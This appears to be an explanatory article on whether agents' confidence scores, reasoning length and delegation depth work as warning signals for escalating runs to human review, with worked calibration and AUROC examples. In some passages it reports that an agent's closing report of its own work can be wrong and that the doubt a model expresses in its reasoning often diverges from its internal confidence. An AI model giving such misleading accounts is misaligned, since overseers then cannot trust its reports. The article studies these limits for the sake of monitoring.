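# Confidence Scores and Reasoning Depth as Warning Signals for AI Agents

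## Confidence scores, chain depth, and how to test them as warning signals

An AI agent is a large language model that works on a task over several steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a command line and reading the results. A run is one complete attempt at a task. People who operate agents rarely have time to check every run by hand, so many watch two numbers that are very easy to collect, confidence and depth. Confidence is a score, usually between 0 and 1 or between 0 and 100, meant to show how likely the agent is to be right. Depth is the length of the chain of reasoning or actions so far. A confidence floor is a rule that stops an action, or sends it to a human, when the score is below a set value, such as 0.8. A depth cap does the same when a run exceeds a set length, such as 25 steps.

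Both rules assume that low scores and long chains go together with mistakes. This is plausible, and anyone with records of finished runs can test it by identifying which runs failed and checking their scores and chain lengths.

### A seven-step run

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a short run in which both numbers are easy to follow. The agents worked on questions from BrowseComp, a test set whose answers are hard to find on the web, and had to write a confidence score from 0 to 100 next to their tool call at every step. One question asked for a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

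The agent eventually found the right answer, Francis L. Bartels. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors and gave a confidence score of 70, then reworded the search (65). Next it looked for Nobel laureates' headmasters instead (60), then combined the clues in a single search (55), which gave it a lead. It opened Bartels's Wikipedia page (85), searched for Nobel winners among the alumni of Mfantsipim School (90), and made a last check (95).

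The run took seven steps, counting each action or tool call as a step. The limit of 80 tool calls that Li and colleagues set did not stop it, and a cap of 25 steps would not have either. A confidence floor of 0.7 applied at every step would have stopped the run at the second search, even though it was on its way to the right answer. The run would have passed if the floor had applied only to the final score.

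A score beside a tool call can mean either step confidence, the stated chance that the current action is right, or a success forecast, the stated chance that the whole run will succeed. A 55 beside a speculative search is reasonable as step confidence, since many searches turn up nothing, but it was too low as a forecast for this run.

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, show how a floor of this kind works in software. Their prompt asks the agent for an action, a confidence between 0 and 1, and an explanation. If the confidence is below a threshold, typically 0.8 or higher, the agent has to reconsider before it acts. To grade a whole run, they combine the scores into one number, trying the last score, the lowest and the average. For the Bartels runs these would be 95, 55 and 74, so the agent's confidence in a run depends on which rule is used.

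### Where a confidence score can come from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is. The probability or score it writes in reply is called stated confidence. This method needs only the model's text, so it works with closed commercial models, and it adds little cost. Its usual weaknesses, according to Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, are that models tend to write high, round numbers and that the wording of the request changes the answer.

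Token probabilities come from the machinery underneath. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software with access to these values can record the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_L$ of the $L$ tokens that the model actually wrote. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, use two standard ways of combining them, the sequence probability (SP) and its length-normalized version (LNSP):

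$$\text{SP} = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_L, \qquad \text{LNSP} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_L)^{1/L}$$

If a four-token action has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, SP (their product) is 0.62 and LNSP (their geometric mean) is 0.89. For a 40-token command with a probability of 0.95 at every token, SP drops to 0.13 while LNSP stays at 0.95. SP mostly penalizes length. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat et al., 2026) reports an SP of practically zero on coding runs, even though 73% of them had succeeded.

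Normalizing fixes the length problem, but token probabilities still measure how predictable the wording is rather than how likely the answer is to be correct. A model can split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", though both name the same city, and it can assign high probability to a wrong file name. Many commercial models also don't expose these probabilities. King and colleagues worked around this by using a second, open model to compute the probability of the agent's final action. This is a reasonable substitute, but it measures how predictable the action was to the second model rather than to the agent.

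Agreement among repeated samples can be measured without access to the model's internals and without asking the model how confident it is. The operator runs the same task several times, with some randomness in the model's choices, and measures how alike the runs are. The idea is that a model's runs will vary more when it is guessing than when it knows the answer. One of Bouchard and Chauhan's measures divides the number of different tools that two runs have in common by the number that appear in either. Suppose the original run used search and page visits. One repeat used the same pair (overlap 1), another added a calculator (2/3), and a third only searched (1/2). The agreement score is the average, 0.72. Bouchard and Chauhan also have a separate model read pairs of runs and judge whether they reached the same outcome. Comparing only the closing messages is easier to set up, but a tool-using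 agent's closing message is often a report of what it did, and that report can be wrong.

Repeats require whole extra runs, three per task in Bouchard and Chauhan's tests and seven in those of Li and colleagues. They are also awkward outside a test environment, because the agent would repeat real actions, such as emailing the same customer four times. And an agent can fail in the same way every time, in which case high agreement would wrongly suggest that it had succeeded.

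Some methods fit more than one of these categories. One shows the model its own transcript, asks whether the task succeeded, and measures the probability of the token "True" instead of having the model write a number, as stated confidence does. Bouchard and Chauhan group it with stated confidence as self-assessment.

### Reasoning length, step count and delegation depth

"Depth" is a looser word than "confidence", and people use it for quantities that have little to do with each other.

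Reasoning length is the number of tokens a model writes as reasoning before an answer or action. It could serve as a warning sign because a model with no clear path may write more. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) offers a more exact explanation. Words such as "maybe" and "wait" tend to appear where the model spreads its probability over several different continuations, and in the reasoning models studied, the number of such tokens rose closely with total length. On this account, reasoning is long partly because the model reached many of these points. But models also reason longer on hard questions that they answer correctly, so length alone doesn't show whether a model is uncertain or the question is hard.

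There are two separate arguments for treating step count as a warning signal. A lost agent tries more things, and each step is another chance to go wrong. Lin and colleagues express the second argument as a formula in which a run of $T$ steps succeeds with probability $(1-\lambda)^T$ if each step fails with probability $\lambda$ and no failure can be repaired. With a 2% failure rate per step, the chance of success is 60% at 25 steps and 36% at 50. But agents do repair failures. Li and colleagues searched runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one change of direction in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The extra steps in a long run may come from the agent wandering or from it recovering from a mistake, and step count alone can't distinguish the two.

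Delegation depth is how many times a task has passed from one agent to another. If a coordinator gives a job to a research agent, which gives part of it to a browsing agent, the browsing agent works at depth two. The Bartels run had a single agent, so its delegation depth was zero. Information may be lost at each hand-off. In the set-up of *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), the receiving agent sees only the first agent's instruction, not the original task or the first agent's reasoning. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows for teams of agents, lists requests that lack necessary information as a recurring cause of failure. In one case, a developer agent handed over a quality check before creating the code branch the check needed. The check failed, and the developer agent never asked for it again once the branch existed.

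The evidence on whether more hand-offs mean more errors is mixed. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that delegate with agents that don't, and found no consistent gain in accuracy from delegating. When a question depended on facts that the coordinating model could not know, delegation could lower accuracy substantially, and the same model did much better when it used the tools itself. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) found that splitting up a ledger-reconciliation task helped once the task was long enough. Each hand-off has a downside, but it also gives the next agent a short, clean context to work from. The paper's model put the break-even point at a task depth of 10, and the divided system did better at 20, 50 and 100, as predicted. A cap on delegation depth that suits short tasks could therefore worsen performance on long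 ones.

### Measures of a good signal

A made-up example with ten runs shows how researchers grade a signal. Five runs have a confidence score of 0.9, and four of them succeed. The other five have a score of 0.6, and two of them succeed. The base rate, the share of all runs that succeed, is 60%. In the formulas, $c_i$ is the score of run $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails.

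Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. Of the runs with a score of 0.8, 80% should succeed, and likewise for every other value:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

In the ten runs, the agent succeeds 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.9 and 40% of the time when its confidence is 0.6, so it is overconfident in both groups.

The expected calibration error (ECE) turns such gaps into one number. It sorts $n$ runs into groups $B_m$ with similar scores, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps by group size:

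$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{success rate}(B_m) - \text{mean confidence}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2 and the groups are equal in size, so ECE is 0.15. Real scores take many values, so someone has to choose how to group them, and that choice affects the ECE. For one token-probability score on a small benchmark, King and colleagues got an ECE of 0.11 with five groups of equal width and 0.17 with twenty.

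The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between score and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Each success at 0.9 adds 0.01 and the one failure there adds 0.81. Each success at 0.6 adds 0.16 and each failure adds 0.36. The total is 2.25, which gives a Brier score of 0.225. Giving every run the base rate of 0.6 would produce 0.24, so these scores are slightly better than using the base rate alone. An old decomposition of the Brier score, which Lin and colleagues recount, explains the small difference. It starts with 0.24, the unavoidable part set by the base rate, subtracts 0.04 for separating better runs from worse ones, and adds 0.025 for poor calibration.

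AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ignores the values of the scores and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a random success has a higher score than a random failure, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_i > c_j \mid y_i = 1,\, y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_i = c_j \mid y_i = 1,\, y_j = 0)$$

Pairing each of the six successes with each of the four failures gives 24 pairs. The success has the higher score in 12 pairs, the same score in 10 and the lower score in 2. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1.0 is perfect ranking, and a value well below 0.5 means failures tend to score higher than successes.

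The risk-coverage curve is the closest of these measures to an operator's decision. For a floor $\gamma$, coverage is the share of runs that pass and risk is the failure rate among them:

$$\text{coverage}(\gamma) = \Pr(c \ge \gamma), \qquad \text{risk}(\gamma) = \Pr(y = 0 \mid c \ge \gamma)$$

With no floor, the example has 100% coverage and a risk of 40%. A floor at 0.7 cuts coverage to 50% and risk to 20%. Moving the floor through all its values traces the curve. Lin and colleagues point out that the curve doesn't account for the effects of an agent stopping halfway, which may waste work already done or leave a half-finished change behind.

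Replacing every score of 0.9 with 0.8 and every 0.6 with 0.4 makes calibration perfect, so ECE falls to zero. AUROC does not change because the runs keep the same order. A floor at 0.7 still stops the same runs, but a floor at 0.5, which stopped none before, now stops half of them.

In the reverse case, a forecaster gives every run a score of 0.7, and 70% of runs succeed. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but every success ties with every failure, so AUROC is 0.5. A floor at or below 0.7 lets every run through and a higher one stops every run, so no floor can separate failures from successes. Devic and colleagues compare this forecaster with another that gives 0.6 to every right answer and 0.5 to every wrong one. The second forecaster's ECE is much worse, at 0.43, yet a floor at 0.55 would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The Brier score is better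 for the second forecaster here, at 0.19 against 0.21 for the constant forecast.

A real confidence score can behave much like the constant forecaster. King and colleagues scored 900 coding runs with the length-normalized token probability of the final action. The scores clustered around an average of 0.69, close to the true success rate of 73%, and ECE was fairly low at 0.10, but AUROC was 0.47. When they instead asked a model to read the finished run and state a probability, ECE was worse, at 0.18, but AUROC rose to 0.66. Choosing the signal with the lower ECE would have meant choosing the token probability, which was no better than chance at separating successful runs from failed ones.

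A step count has to be converted to a probability before its calibration, ECE or Brier score can be measured. For a count of 31, that means estimating how often 31-step runs succeed. AUROC and the risk-coverage curve can use step counts directly, with short runs treated like high confidence scores.

### A floor at 0.7 on 1,000 runs

In a larger invented example with a middling signal, 300 of 1,000 runs fail, and the operator escalates every run with a confidence score below 0.7 to a human.

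| | Score 0.7 or higher: let through | Score below 0.7: escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Succeeded | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Total | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

The floor escalates 190 runs and catches 120 of the 300 failures, so its recall, the share of failures caught, is 40%. Its precision, the share of escalated runs that are failures, is 63%. The other 70 escalated runs were fine, so reviewers spend over a third of their time on sound work. Of the 810 runs let through, 180 fail, or 22%.

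Escalating 190 runs at random would catch about 57 failures and leave the failure rate among the rest at 30%. Using the score catches roughly twice as many. Knowing only which side of the floor a run falls on gives an AUROC of 0.65. But more than a fifth of the 810 approved runs still fail, and most failures score above the floor.

On an easier task, a larger share of the same signal's warnings are false alarms. If it still flags 40% of failures and 10% of successes, but only 50 runs in 1,000 fail, it escalates 115 runs, of which 20 are failures. About five out of six reviews are therefore unnecessary. The failure rate among the runs let through is 3.4%, down from 5%. AUROC is unchanged. Whether escalating these runs is worthwhile on either task depends on how the harm from a missed failure compares with the effort of a needless review.

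The table also doesn't show what happens after escalation. If reviewers repair all 120 failures that reach them, 18% of all runs end badly instead of 30%. If they repair half and spoil none of the 70 good runs, 24% end badly.

### Does it rank, is it true, does acting on it help?

These examples involve three separate questions that are easy to confuse: whether a signal ranks successes above failures, whether its value matches the actual success rate, and whether acting on it improves outcomes. Experiments often answer only one.

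There is more data on ranking than on the other questions. Bouchard and Chauhan tested five models on four sets of multi-turn tasks, including airline, retail and telecom customer service, and computed AUROC for the main kinds of score.

| Kind of score | Extra work per run | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | none | 0.63 |
| Self-assessment, including stated confidence | one more model call | 0.69 |
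| Agreement on actions | three more runs | 0.71 |
| Agreement on final messages | three more runs, six text comparisons | 0.60 |
| Agreement on outcome, according to a judge model | three more runs, three judge calls | 0.69 |

The averages overstate how well some methods did, because they use the best variant of each method for each model and task set, and some methods had more variants than others. Token probabilities had the most variants and still did poorly. They were also erratic. For one model on the telecom tasks, averaging the sequence probability over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first step gave 0.23. No kind of score was reliable across all models and task sets. Asking the model for its confidence works well for how little compute it takes, and action agreement's lead over it is too small to mean much with so few tasks.

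Li and colleagues' web-research experiments are unusual in covering all three questions. Stated confidence ranked runs well at the end, with an average AUROC of 0.85 across five models and three benchmarks, but halfway through, no signal they tested did better than 0.60. Confidence was a poor estimate of the chance of success throughout. At the halfway point, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs went on to succeed, an ECE of 0.46. At the end, ECE was still 0.34. Final scores were therefore quite useful for picking out which runs to distrust, but an operator who took a score of 0.7 to mean a 70% chance of success would have been badly misled.

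Of the runs with a halfway score below 0.8, 68% failed, only slightly more than the 62% of all runs that failed. Flagging runs with a final score below 0.8 had a precision of 95% but caught only 46% of failures. Raising the final-score threshold to 0.9 caught 76% of failures, with a precision of 88%.

Good precision does not settle whether to step in. Lin and colleagues, following earlier work, define the value of an intervention as the expected outcome if someone intervenes minus the expected outcome if the agent carries on:

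$$A = \mathbb{E}[\text{utility} \mid \text{intervene}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{utility} \mid \text{continue}]$$

Two runs can have the same chance of failing but very different values of $A$. An agent that has opened the wrong file can close it, while one that is about to email the wrong person won't be able to take the message back. Bouchard and Chauhan say that their scores predict success after the fact, and that they did not test whether acting on the scores during a run would prevent harm.

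Li and colleagues tested two policies for acting on confidence scores in web research. One, like the method of Zhang and colleagues, checked the score at every step and made the agent stop and rethink whenever the score fell below 0.8. The other let the agent finish, and if the final score was below 0.9, it restarted the task with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong, for up to ten attempts. With a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy for both models on all three benchmarks.

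## Answering or abstaining: what a model's stated confidence tracks

A single question with a known answer is the simplest setting for studying a confidence score. The model uses no tools and takes no earlier steps, so the score can't be ambiguous between the current action and the whole run. If stated confidence is a weak guide here, agents start with that weakness before a long task adds its own difficulties.

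### The 2022 and 2023 results

Early findings were fairly optimistic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to an option, not as a number it wrote. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task, but were less well calibrated there.

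OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) compared the model before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

Later work showed that a simple correction can repair much of this kind of damage. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, took the log-probabilities $\ell$ of the answer options, divided them by a number $T$ fitted on separate questions, and turned them back into probabilities. The confidence score is the corrected probability of the chosen option $\hat{y}$:

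$$c = \text{softmax}(\ell / T)_{\hat{y}}$$

For four post-trained models on two datasets, the best $T$ was between 3.4 and 7.8, so the raw probabilities were far too extreme. After the correction, their ECE was between 0.02 and 0.07, compared with 0.09 to 0.50 for the confidence scores that the same models wrote.

In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions. The learned confidence tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other domains it tracked how strongly the model's answers concentrated on one option. In those domains, it therefore misses consistent mistakes, just as agreement among repeated samples does.

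### Answering first, then deciding whether to stand by the answer

Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asked whether stated confidence is mainly an estimate of correctness. In the first phase of the experiment, a model answers a question. In a separate request, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be right, either on a scale of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. In the second phase, the model sees the question and its answer again, without the confidence score, and chooses whether to show the answer to a user or abstain.

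GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B did this without reasoning first. Some of their questions came from SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that the experiment turned into multiple choice with four options. The rest came from the science and mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. Every SimpleQA question had a right answer among its options, but the instructions for the second phase warned that some questions had none and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

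On SimpleQA, GPT-4o abstained after 65% of its correct answers and 85% of its incorrect ones, while Qwen 3 abstained after 7% and 13%, respectively. Both models were right about 64% of the time before abstentions, so they differ mostly in caution. Out of 2,000 answers, GPT-4o withheld about 610 wrong ones and 830 right ones, and 80% of those it kept were correct. Qwen 3 kept almost all of its answers, and its accuracy rose only from 65% to 66%.

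The decision to abstain is a weak warning signal, with an AUROC of about 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Qwen 3. The decision also depends heavily on the wording of the request. When Kumaran removed the cautionary sentences, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%.

### The decision-truth gap

The experiment gives two outcomes for every answer: whether it was right, and whether the model stood by it. A confidence score can predict both, and the decision-truth gap is the difference in how well it does so:

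$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

In the first term, the answers the model stood by take the place of successes. The gap is near zero if a score predicts both outcomes equally well, and positive if it is better at predicting the decision. These are the SimpleQA results for the same two models:

| Model and score | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for abstention | Gap |
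|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, stated as a label | 0.59 | 0.71 | +0.12 |
| GPT-4o, stated as a number | 0.61 | 0.84 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o, option probability | 0.74 | 0.84 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3, stated as a label | 0.56 | 0.65 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3, stated as a number | 0.63 | 0.88 | +0.25 |
| Qwen 3, option probability | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.06 |

Qwen 3's number from 0 to 100 thus predicted very well whether it would stand by an answer, but poorly whether the answer was right. Across all the models, datasets and wordings Kumaran tried, the average gap for stated confidence was +0.16. The average gap for option probability was close to zero, though GPT-4o and Gemma 3 on SimpleQA were exceptions. In one case, Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, stated confidence predicted nothing because the model gave a score of 100 in 292 of 296 usable replies.

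Even a good estimate of correctness would predict whether a model abstains better than it predicts whether the model's answers are right. Suppose a model withholds every answer it rates below 0.7. Its ratings then predict abstention perfectly, but they can't predict correctness perfectly, because some answers rated 0.6 are right and some rated 0.9 are wrong.

To test whether this was the whole explanation, Kumaran used a straight-line fit to remove from each stated score the part that option probability could account for. The argument is that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should predict nothing. For the label scores, the remainder still predicted abstention in all eight combinations of model and dataset, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. In the reverse test, what was left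 of option probability after removing stated confidence still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects "commit-readiness", the model's disposition to stand by its answer. The test doesn't quite establish that this disposition is separate from the model's belief that the answer is correct. A single bad estimate of correctness could influence both the stated score and the later decision to answer or abstain, and its errors would then predict abstention without predicting correctness. The distinction matters little for setting a confidence floor, because in either case the score predicts what the model will do better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

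Measurements inside Gemma 4 support the same conclusion. Kumaran recorded the model's internal activations just after its answer, before any mention of abstaining, and trained simple classifiers on them. The classifiers predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94 and whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. This suggests that the decision was largely determined before the option to abstain was mentioned.

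### The same model with reasoning switched on

The second part of the experiment used models that reason before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode. It added two harder datasets, the difficult part of SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, here with free-form answers). The models had access to their own reasoning both when rating their confidence and when deciding whether to abstain.

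The gap did not go away. It was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a median of +0.16, against +0.13 for the same kind of score in the models that did not reason. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Qwen 3 took part in both modes, which allows a closer comparison, using the label scores:

| Qwen 3 235B | SimpleQA, no reasoning | SimpleQA, reasoning | MMLU-Pro, no reasoning | MMLU-Pro, reasoning |
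|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 81% | 43% | 87% |
| ECE | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| AUROC for correctness | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Abstained after correct answers | 7% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Abstained after wrong answers | 13% | 13% | 40% | 18% |
| Decision-truth gap | +0.10 | +0.16 | +0.05 | +0.18 |

Reasoning made the model much more accurate and its confidence much better calibrated, but it hardly changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU-Pro, the number of wrong answers that reached the user fell from about 170 to about 50 out of 500 because the model made fewer mistakes, but it withheld a smaller share of its mistakes than before.

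### Why studies of reasoning and overconfidence disagree

Several papers report that reasoning makes models overconfident, while others report that it improves calibration. Fu and colleagues had seven models answer multiple-choice questions on a wide range of topics, once directly and once after reasoning. The models gave their chosen option a higher probability after reasoning, whether it was right or wrong. The title of the version published in 2026 adds that this happens especially when the models are wrong. Right answers tend to start with a higher probability, so that probability has less room to rise.

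*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei et al., 2025) found that reasoning models often stated confidence above 85%, particularly for incorrect answers, and that deeper reasoning made them more overconfident. Asking a model to check its reasoning for flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their calibration improved as the reasoning went on, and it got worse when the researchers cut out passages in which a model backtracked or tried another approach. The Decoder reported a similar result from a smaller Johns Hopkins University study, which used only 30 competition mathematics problems. With more time to reason, the two models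 in that study became better at judging when they could answer.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Fu and colleagues measured the probability of an answer after the model had written an argument for it, and that probability is nearly always high. In Kumaran's tests on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, the average probability of the leading option had passed 0.99 by the time the model had completed 95% of its reasoning. For Qwen 3 on SimpleQA, option probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.73 without reasoning and 0.56 with it. Yoon and colleagues measured stated confidence, which does not saturate in the same way.

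Results can also conflict when all the studies measure stated confidence, because reasoning raises both confidence and accuracy. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions without reasoning and gets 50 right, stating 0.8 confidence in the right answers and 0.7 in the wrong ones. With reasoning, it gets 85 right and states 0.95 confidence in the right answers and 0.9 in the wrong ones. Calibration improves, since average confidence now exceeds accuracy by 9 percentage points instead of 25. But confidence rises more in wrong answers than in right ones, and rejecting answers below 0.75 confidence no longer removes any of the errors, though it removed all of them without reasoning.

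Qwen 3's MMLU-Pro results partly fit this pattern. With reasoning, the model's accuracy rose from 43% to 87%, much more than its average confidence did. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it must have been at most about 0.75 without reasoning and at least about 0.82 with it.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. With reasoning on, Qwen 3 had an ECE of 0.05 on MMLU-Pro and 0.67 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it got only 9% of the questions right. The other three reasoning models were also poorly calibrated on that exam, with ECEs between 0.43 and 0.67. Studies will therefore tend to find good calibration on questions the models can mostly answer and severe overconfidence on very hard ones. An agent's operator usually doesn't know in advance which kind the next task will be.

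### Doubt in the wording of the reasoning

Readers also pick up confidence from the way a model writes. A line of reasoning full of "perhaps" and "let me check" seems less sure than one that moves briskly to its conclusion. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether this wording matches the model's internal confidence. For each step $s$ of the reasoning, a judge model rated how decisive the language was, $D(s)$, and another measure estimated internal confidence, $C(s)$. The step's faithfulness is one minus the distance between them:

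$$F(s) = 1 - |D(s) - C(s)|$$

Faithfulness is different from calibration. A model that is sure of a wrong answer and states it decisively is perfectly faithful, because its wording matches its confidence, even though the answer is wrong.

Researchers have no agreed way to measure a model's internal confidence, so Gani and colleagues used three measures. The first combined the model's hidden states with its token probabilities, the second used token probabilities alone, and the third regenerated steps and checked whether they came out the same. Across seven models and five datasets, the confidence a model expressed in words often did not match its internal confidence, and training a model to reason did not by itself improve the match. Prompts that help non-reasoning models express doubt more faithfully mostly did not help reasoning models.

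The three measures also disagreed with one another, which makes any single faithfulness score hard to trust. A distilled 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 was more faithful on average than QwQ-32B by the first two measures, but slightly less faithful by the third.

The wording of the reasoning became more hesitant on harder questions, but accuracy fell much more. QwQ-32B got 87% of competition mathematics problems right and 11% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, while its decisiveness fell only from 0.75 to 0.55. An overseer who reads the reasoning for signs of doubt would get some warning that the second set was hard, but would have little reason to suspect that nearly nine in ten answers were wrong.

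### Whether confidence causes a model to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that higher internal confidence made models less likely to abstain. The paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* before the work on commitment and correctness, describes a four-phase experiment by Google DeepMind. In September 2026, German-language media reported that AI models can recognize their own uncertainty, and Heute described the experiment in *KI hat jetzt Selbstzweifel* ("AI now has self-doubt"). A teaser for t3n's coverage (2026) reversed the result, saying that higher confidence made models more likely to abstain.

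GPT-4o first answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions with no option to abstain and got 64% right. When the researchers added "abstain" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it on 57% of the questions. The option probability from the first round predicted these choices far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. GPT-4o behaved as if it had a soft threshold at about 77%, where it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

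To test whether confidence affects abstention rather than only correlating with it, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. They chose 25 questions on which Gemma 3 27B had strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. The difference between the average activations for the two groups gave a direction, which they added to or subtracted from the model's activations on 500 other questions. Gemma 3 abstained on 28% of these questions without steering, 66.5% when steered toward low confidence, and 7.0% when steered toward high confidence.

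A direction inside the model controls whether it answers, and the researchers could strengthen or weaken it. It is less clear that this direction represents the model's estimate of whether its answer is right. The researchers built it from the margin between the best answer and the option to abstain, so it necessarily includes the model's willingness to abstain. In their statistical analysis, they attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstain option to the real answers, but that shift is very close to being the decision to answer.

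Kumaran's later experiment with Gemma 4 addresses part of this problem. It took the direction from high and low stated confidence, recorded before the model had been told about abstaining, and removed the part shared with option probability. Steering along what remained still changed how often the model abstained, which supports the view that the state behind stated confidence has a causal role, at least in that model. The written score itself can't have caused the decision, because it wasn't in the model's input when the model decided.

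A signal can control whether a model answers without reliably predicting whether the answer is correct. In Gemma 3, the activations at the position where Kumaran and colleagues intervened predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. Moving from the strongest high-confidence steering to the strongest low-confidence steering cut the share of questions answered from 93% to 33.5%, but accuracy on the answered questions rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%.

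In the last phase, Kumaran and colleagues wrote the confidence floor into the prompt, as operators often try to do. They told GPT-4o to answer only if it was more than a given percentage confident, and varied the percentage from 0 to 100. The model abstained more at higher floors, but it did not apply them as written. When its option probability was 80%, it already abstained half the time at a stated floor of about 46%. By the same fitted formula, at a stated floor of 80% it would abstain half the time even when it was 99% confident.

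Gemma 3 made the opposite error, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions with the same prompt until the stated floor reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80% when the floor was 100%. Operators therefore have to test a floor set in the prompt with the exact model and wording they will use, whereas a floor set in software at least stops anything that scores below the number they chose.

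## Length of written reasoning as a sign of a wrong answer

Unlike stated confidence, reasoning length needs no special request. Software can count it for any model whose reasoning is visible.

In October 2025, Devic and colleagues tested how well the length of a model's written reasoning predicts wrong answers. They ran six open reasoning models, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion, on ten datasets ranging from trivia to medical exams. They also asked each model to state its confidence in three ways: as a phrase such as "Highly Likely", as a number from 0 to 100, and together with its five best guesses. They counted shorter reasoning as higher confidence. For every model, the average AUROC of length was within 0.02 to 0.03 of the average for stated confidence. Length was a much weaker signal in the ordinary Qwen2.5 models that all six were built from.

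The two signals also worked well together. Devic and colleagues rescaled stated confidence $c$ and length $L$ so that both had the same average and spread within a dataset, then combined them:

$$s_i = \frac{c_i - \bar{c}}{\sigma_c} - \frac{L_i - \bar{L}}{\sigma_L}$$

Suppose the average confidence is 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the average length is 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000. An answer with a confidence of 0.95 after 8,000 tokens scores 1 − 2 = −1, while one with a confidence of 0.85 after 3,000 tokens scores 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the less confident answer ranks higher. For the 32B models, this sum did better than confidence or length alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Setting the averages requires a batch of earlier answers, but they don't have to be labeled right or wrong.

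### Three explanations for the link

Devic and colleagues looked first at words such as "maybe", which they call forking tokens. To identify them, they used entropy, which is highest when many next tokens are about equally likely:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

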